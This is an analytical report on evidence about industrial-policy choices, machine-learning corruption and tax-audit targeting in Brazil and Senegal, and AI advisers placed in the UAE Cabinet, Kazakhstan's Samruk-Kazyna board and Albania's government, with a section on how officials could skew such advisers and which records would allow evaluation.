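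The last row of the table is some evidence against the simplest account of capture, in which the biggest local industries get themselves onto the list. The evidence is weak because a small industry can also have political influence.

*How 'Smart' Are Smart Specialization Strategies?*, by Di Cataldo, Monastiriotis and Rodríguez-Pose, examined 244 regional and national strategies and was more critical. Information services appeared in 69% of them and medical sciences in 64%. Most regional strategies listed 18 industries or fewer, but Calabria in southern Italy listed 48. Better-governed regions chose fewer industries, while a region's growth, unemployment, patents and education did little to explain how many it chose.

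Di Cataldo and colleagues conclude that regions mostly mimicked their neighbours, which goes further than their evidence. Their statistical test compares how many priorities neighbouring regions chose, not which ones. A region whose neighbours listed ten more industries listed about two more itself, and this pattern was clear only among regions with weaker governments. This is consistent with the table, where a neighbour's choice of a particular industry had no clear effect. Di Cataldo and colleagues also sorted the strategies into five groups by industry and found that these matched existing strengths reasonably well. For example, many of the regions that emphasised leisure and culture were tourist areas.

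The long lists are harder to explain as honest mistakes. Every listed industry could receive EU money, so leaving one out made enemies and gained the region little. Di Cataldo and colleagues suspect some strategies followed a "something for everybody" logic. A better ranking would not fix this, but a limit on the number of priorities might.

Funding can also push choices towards fashionable technology. Di Cataldo and colleagues cite Crescenzi and co-authors' study of an earlier scheme in southern Italy, in which firms proposed their own research projects. To improve their chances of funding, firms tended to choose technology too advanced for the local economy, and the scheme did little for investment or jobs. An AI adviser that helped applicants write more impressive proposals would make this problem worse.

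Neither study tracked whether the industries chosen in the strategies grew, so they can show that officials departed from the theory's advice but not that following it would have produced better results.

### Predicting corruption from town accounts

A mayor benefits from learning about reminder letters, but evidence of corruption threatens the mayor, so it is useful only when someone else has it.

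In 2003 Brazil began choosing municipalities by lottery for anti-corruption audits. A federal agency sends 10 to 15 auditors to each one for about two weeks and publishes what they find. The lottery was meant to make selection fair, and it also produced unusually good data for a prediction model. If officials had audited only the towns they already suspected, a model trained on the results would have partly learned which towns officials suspected.

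In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021) matched these audits with 797 items from each municipality's accounts, such as transport spending and debt. They counted a municipality as corrupt if auditors had found severe irregularities such as fraud, favouritism or inflated invoices. They trained XGBoost, the tree-based method also used to forecast new exports, on four-fifths of the cases and tested it on the other fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every fifth.

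The model classified 72% of the test cases correctly. Answering "not corrupt" every time would have scored 58%, and simpler statistical models did no better. Given one corrupt and one clean case, the model rated the corrupt one as riskier about 78% of the time.

The model doesn't give auditors simple warning signs. It did not use 351 of the 797 budget items, and only 39 of the rest consistently raised or consistently lowered the predicted risk. High spending on an item might look suspicious in one town and normal in another, depending on the rest of the budget. But the items the model relied on most appeared more often in the auditors' written reports, which suggests it was detecting real misuse of money.

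Ash and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the agency used the predictions to choose the roughly 203 municipalities it audits each year.

| How the agency picks municipalities | Share of audits that find corruption |
|---|---|
| Lottery | 47% |
| Highest predicted risk | 86% |
| Highest predicted risk, with equal audit rates for each political party | 84% |
| Lowest predicted risk | 3% |

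Targeted audits would have uncovered almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits. The published version, *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (2025), also reports this result. It would have taken 203 random audits to find as many corrupt municipalities as 111 targeted ones. Treating the parties equally reduced detection very little, which matters because accusations of bias could end the use of such a system.

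The last row shows why the auditor's independence matters. Someone who wanted to protect corrupt mayors could use the same model to send auditors to clean towns, and the resulting reports would make the country look almost free of corruption. More accurate predictions make this deception easier. A government that gives an AI system a formal post, as Albania has, still needs to decide who controls where its warnings go and who must act on them.

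Ash and colleagues recommend keeping some audits random, so that even apparently safe towns risk inspection and the results keep the model up to date. Without random audits, mayors who learned which budget items raise their predicted risk could move stolen money into other items. Random audits are a partial safeguard against this, so the simulated gains are probably an upper limit on what targeting would achieve over many years.

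In *What Predicts Corruption?*, Colonnelli, Gallego and Prem (2019) also predicted corruption in Brazilian municipalities well, using features such as private business activity, financial development and the population's skills. A mayor can't easily fake these features, but a score based on them could cast suspicion on an honest mayor because of the town's circumstances.

A similar model could look for theft of industrial subsidies if a government first audited a random share of the subsidies. It would do much less about capture, most of which is legal. When a ministry renews a tariff because a manufacturer lobbied for it, auditors would find no fraud to train the model on.

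### Algorithms and inspectors in Senegal

Random selection is a weak benchmark, because an experienced auditor would probably do better. Two studies in Senegal instead compared algorithms with officials and reached opposite results.

In the first, inspectors chose half of the country's annual tax audits, and an algorithm chose the other half by scoring each taxpayer's risk with transparent rules. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, found that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, uncovered 47% less evasion and gave worse value for money. Another version of the paper puts the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%, so its exact size is uncertain, and reports that the algorithm did not reduce corruption.

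The inspectors' own choices uncovered more evasion than the algorithm's, so they may have known things about local businesses that the tax records left out, the kind of scattered knowledge Hayek described. The missing audits are therefore not clear evidence of obstruction by inspectors who resented the algorithm or had friends to protect.

The second study, carried out during Senegal's first digital property tax census, compared an algorithm with officials' previous method of estimating what each property would rent for. According to a World Bank blog post about the research, officials had visited properties, talked to the occupants and used their own judgement. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, attribute the gap in performance to how little the officials knew, not to collusion with owners. Taxpayers who owed the same amount didn't mind whether an algorithm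 had set it.

The algorithm did well on rents and badly on tax evasion, perhaps because rents depend largely on things a census can record, such as a building's size and location, while tax evaders hide what an auditor needs to know. Choosing an industry resembles both tasks, since a planner can look up wages and trade figures but not a firm's real plans.

The Senegalese results also show that a ministry can't judge its officials by how often they follow an algorithm's advice. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are good, and officials reject 20. If 15 of those 20 were bad, 81% of the accepted recommendations are good. If all 20 were good, and officials rejected them because a minister's friends would lose out, only 63% of the accepted recommendations are good.

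To tell the two apart, a ministry needs to know what would have happened if officials had accepted the advice they rejected. A tax agency can easily find this out by carrying out a random sample of the audits its inspectors turned down, but a ministry can't build a random sample of rejected steelworks. It could still require officials to record why they rejected a recommendation and what they expect to happen instead, so that an outside auditor could compare their reasons and expectations with the results.

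## AI advisers already inside governments

Researchers could evaluate the algorithms in Brazil and Senegal because officials had recorded whom auditors visited and what the auditors found. Governments have published much less about the AI advisers they have brought into cabinets and boardrooms, but the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan have released enough to show roughly how theirs work.

Neither country built its adviser to pick industries. Tools for that job are usually more specialised, such as the platform that tracks industries in China's Shandong province or the list of products Harvard researchers drew up for the Emirates. But the advisers could still influence industrial policy, because cabinets approve industrial strategies and Kazakhstan's adviser has a seat on the board of a state company that owns much of the country's heavy industry.

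### Thirty-two advisers for one cabinet

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the Emirati prime minister, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). It would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse their decisions immediately and give technical advice. Advisory members don't normally vote, though Sheikh Mohammed did not state this in the announcement.

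On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved a more specific system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. The government's own account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, describes 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet. They compare each subject with practice abroad and with national priorities, base their recommendations on "an approved set of inputs and sources", and follow up on decisions around the clock. The news site tbreak (2026) adds, citing press reports, that the system links new subjects to past Cabinet decisions.

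Industrial policy will go through this system. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a national ecotourism policy and reviewed a policy on medicines. But the Media Office does not explain who approves the sources, whether ministers have to respond to a recommendation, or how the 32 advisers relate to the system announced in 2025.

The Cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions with the support of agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In January the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, promised at Davos that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). Software that helps write decisions as well as advise on them can still be consistent with that promise, provided a minister reads its output closely enough to be able to reject it.

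The September announcement gives no figures on the adviser's effect, which is reasonable for a launch. The 70% figure in circulation comes from an earlier project that uses AI to draft laws. Middle East AI News, a newsletter edited with the help of AI, reports in one place that the project was designed to speed up lawmaking by up to 70% and in another that it did so. Even if it did, the figure measures speed, not the quality of the laws. On 25 November the Cabinet approved another AI platform for government, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

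### A vote at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund

Samruk-Kazyna is a state holding company that controls many of Kazakhstan's largest businesses in oil, gas, uranium, railways and electricity. It has $96 billion in assets, and its 2021 revenue equalled 14% of GDP (Smolina 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*). Its founders modelled it on Singapore's state investment company, Temasek. Unlike Singapore's government, which stays out of Temasek's individual investments, Kazakhstan's government helps set the priorities of its national companies, and the prime minister chairs Samruk-Kazyna's board.

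On 26 September 2025 Kazakhstan's government, the only shareholder of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, elected an AI system to the fund's board. The system, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presents SKAI as an independent digital member with voting rights. It can draw on regulations and on the board's decisions since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a telecoms company in the fund's portfolio, so the data stay in the country.

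SKAI's first meeting was in October 2025. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) reports that SKAI contributed a set of purchasing figures. Over nine months, the Fund's companies had bought 721 billion tenge of goods (roughly $1.5 billion) from domestic producers, 75% more than a year earlier. The same account lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers the year before. The previous year's figures look wrong, because there can hardly be fewer contracts than producers. The press office may have made the mistake, but it appears in the only detailed public example of SKAI's work.

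Samruk-Kazyna's board decides by simple majority, but the fund publishes each director's attendance and not their votes, so it is harder to find out how SKAI has voted. *Board of Directors and its Committees*, from the fund's annual report for 2025, records that SKAI, a computer program, took part in 6 of the 7 meetings held after its election. A note says that directors missed meetings "for objective reasons" but gives no specific reason for SKAI's absence.

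The board held 21 meetings that year, 5 in person and 16 by absentee ballot. At least one of SKAI's six meetings must therefore have been held by absentee ballot, with somebody filling in SKAI's ballot for it.

SKAI's seat on the board of Samruk-Kazyna also poses a legal problem. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, notes that Kazakhstan's company law allows only natural people to be directors and bars directors from delegating their duties. People have to upload SKAI's documents and sign its ballots, which a court could treat as delegation. When minority shareholders objected, the Fund cited a rule that its shareholder elects the board. Ospanov replies that this rule covers who chooses directors, not who is eligible, and advises investors to get written guarantees in case a court annuls a decision.

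SKAI's vote probably matters less than lawyers' focus on it suggests. The board has eight members, so its vote changes the result only if the other seven split four to three. A recommendation from SKAI that all seven read before voting could have much more influence.

Samruk-Kazyna measures the effect of some of its AI. It credits ABAI, which helps run oil fields, with 12,000 extra tonnes of oil in 2025. ABAI also cut the time needed to prepare a decision about pumping water into a reservoir from 40 hours to 2. Samruk-Kazyna values the system's effect at 1.5 billion tenge in 2025 and projects 326 billion by 2030. It claims that SKAI improves analysis and continuity but gives no measurement of either.

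Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Олжас Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026), the official readout of the board's meeting on 27 August 2026, does not mention SKAI. The Fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, told the directors that revenue, operating earnings and net profit were each 4% to 7% above plan.

On 11 November Kazakh authorities detained Zhakupov on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. This remains an allegation. On 1 December President Tokayev called the Fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency" and alleged corruption going back to earlier managements, as Smolina reports. He also criticised its boards as ineffective (Omirgazy, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). Nothing the Fund has published shows whether SKAI's analysis ever contained a warning about any of this, or whether the human directors, most of whom had been there much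 longer, ever gave one.

### What the governments hope to gain

Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026) quotes experts from a national training programme who expect the Emirati Cabinet's AI advisers to trace policy effects across ministries, such as the effects of a transport policy on the economy, infrastructure and the environment. One of them, Mohammed Al Ketbi, argues that a decision is only as good as its results, and that AI can track progress and identify delays. Another wants clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability to accompany the technology. This call for safeguards carries some weight because it comes from a supporter of the project.

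Kazakhstan's government argues that SKAI reduces the influence of "human factors" and makes the Fund more transparent. The transparency claim is hard to accept while outsiders can't see the advice. A better argument is that SKAI, which has every decision since 2008, could help the board remember them. Between February 2025 and April 2026, four different people from the president's staff served on the board, and for several months none did. A newcomer could ask SKAI what the board had promised a company and when its support was due to end. The board also issued 213 instructions in 2025, which is a lot for directors who met in person five times to track.

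Following up on projects may be the most valuable use of these systems in industrial policy, since better monitoring helps every project. Both governments are right to try this, though neither has yet shown that its system catches delays officials would have missed.

### Capturing the adviser

Firms and politicians who want to skew a policy can also try to skew the advice behind it. If the adviser is an AI, they can try to do this in several ways, such as by influencing the people who build and run it.

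Albania went further than the other two governments and gave an AI system the title of minister. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, and said it would take over decisions on public tenders to prevent corruption. Prosecutors have since accused senior officials at the state's information technology agency, which built Diella, of rigging tenders. The accusations concern the agency's contracts and are not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella. But whoever can change a system's instructions can change its answers, and in Albania that power lay with an agency that awards contracts itself.

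SKAI raises a subtler version of the same problem. The board exists partly to supervise the Fund's management, yet the Fund supplies SKAI's documents, and Kazakhtelecom, one of the Fund's companies, runs the computers. Human directors must declare such connections. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a member with a conflict of interest does not vote on the matter, and the minutes record it. A person who depended on Kazakhtelecom this much would presumably have to abstain on anything that affected it, but the Fund does not explain whether SKAI does. SKAI's status as a director is also unclear. The Fund told the stock exchange that it had elected SKAI as an independent director, as Ospanov notes, but it leaves SKAI out of its own count of four independent directors. The exchange included SKAI when it reported in May 2026 that the board consisted of "eight people" (KASE, *Composition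 of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed*, 2026).

An approved list of sources can keep out invented references and documents that lobbyists have planted online. It also gives whoever approves it a great deal of power over the AI's advice, without any change to the software. A ministry could include its consultants' studies of a steel project and leave out the national auditor's report, and the adviser's account of the project could then be misleading even if every sentence were accurate.

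An archive of past decisions has its own bias. Suppose, as an invented example, that a board approved 95 of its last 100 proposals and only 40 of those 95 turned out to be worth the money. A system that learned to imitate the board would match it 95% of the time while backing 55 bad projects. To do better, it would need to know how each project turned out, and boards rarely record that in their minutes. SKAI learned from decisions going back to 2008, and the president now says the Fund's problems also go back to its previous managements.

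Officials can also ask an adviser about a project without asking whether to pursue it. In August 2025 the board expanded the list of projects it uses to judge the Fund's managers, adding some that the president had ordered and others connected with a large polyethylene plant from a government plan. Officials could ask an adviser on that board whether the plant was on schedule, but the government had already decided that Kazakhstan should make polyethylene.

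An AI system's answer about the Fund's purchasing depends heavily on the question. It would correctly answer 75% if asked how much support for domestic producers had grown. If asked how many producers benefited, it would find that the number had fallen from 516 to 497, so the average supplier's sales to the Fund had risen by about 80%. It would probably find nothing in the Fund's records if asked whether any of these suppliers could sell to a customer who was free to buy elsewhere. South Korea asked its exporters a similar question. Whether suppliers can do this matters more in Kazakhstan than in most countries, because its state companies give local goods priority, pay suppliers 30% in advance and sign long contracts with them.

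Finally, officials can publicise only the advice they like, or reword a proposal until the adviser approves it. Suppose an adviser rejects a bad project 80% of the time and judges each rewording independently. The chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 67%. A minister who stops at the first approval and shows the cabinet only that answer can present a favourable AI assessment of a bad project without anyone altering the system.

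Targets for using AI can encourage uses that don't affect decisions. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, wants up to 70% of decisions taken with AI support within two years. If that applied to the 79 matters its board considered in 2025, about 55 would need AI support. The fund could meet the target by having software summarise the papers, without changing any decision.

Ministers' freedom to ignore an adviser is still worth protecting, because advisers are sometimes wrong and ministers answer for the results. Removing it would also give lobbyists more to gain from the other kinds of capture, since once they had influenced the system they would no longer need to persuade a minister. Making it harder for ministers to ignore advice secretly would help.

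### Records an evaluation would need

Evaluators can't tell from press releases or attendance figures how often officials follow an AI adviser or how much it improves their decisions. Most of the missing records are easy to keep, but officials have to start keeping them before they make the decisions being evaluated.

| Record | What an evaluator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each director's or minister's provisional choice, written down before seeing the advice | Whether the advice changed anything |
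| Every question put to the system and every answer, with dates | Whether officials kept asking until they got the answer they wanted |
| The sources, instructions and model version in use, and who changed them | Whether somebody altered the system before a particular decision |
| The final decision, each member's vote and the reasons for rejecting advice | Whether officials rejected bad advice or inconvenient advice |
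| Dated forecasts with probabilities, such as an 80% chance that a plant opens by June | Whether the system forecasts well, and better than the officials do |
| Results for all projects, including the abandoned ones and, where possible, the rejected ones | Whether the advice led to better projects |

Governments are least likely to have a record of the provisional choice, meaning what decision-makers preferred before they saw the advice. Without it, nobody can tell whether an adviser persuaded a board or agreed with it. If directors recorded a view on all 79 matters in a year and the advice changed one in ten, an evaluator would have about eight cases, which is too few for a reliable average but enough to study closely.

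A stronger test would withhold the advice from the board on a random half of routine matters, such as supply contracts of similar size. An auditor would later compare costs and delays in the two groups. This wouldn't work for a one-off project like a polyethylene plant, but it could show whether the system is good at the work it does most often.

Cabinets have good reasons for secrecy, and the Emirati system's rules protect the confidentiality of ministers' discussions. A government that can't publish the records immediately can publish them after a delay, as many central banks do with their minutes, or open them to an auditor who reports only the totals. The auditor would have to be independent of the agency that runs the system. Self-assessment would be a poor substitute. Samruk-Kazyna's board reviewed its own performance that way in 2025, but the Fund's rules also require an outside consultant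 to assess the board at least once every three years, and that consultant could assess SKAI too.

Kazakhstan has an earlier opportunity to check SKAI's advice. Aq Zhaiyq's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева* reports that Tokayev has ordered the government to assess the Fund's managers by 31 March 2027. If the Fund has kept records of SKAI's recommendations, the reviewers could check what SKAI recommended before the board voted on the contracts and projects that now look worst. They would also need to check a sample of ordinary decisions, because a system that warned about everything would also have warned about the bad ones.
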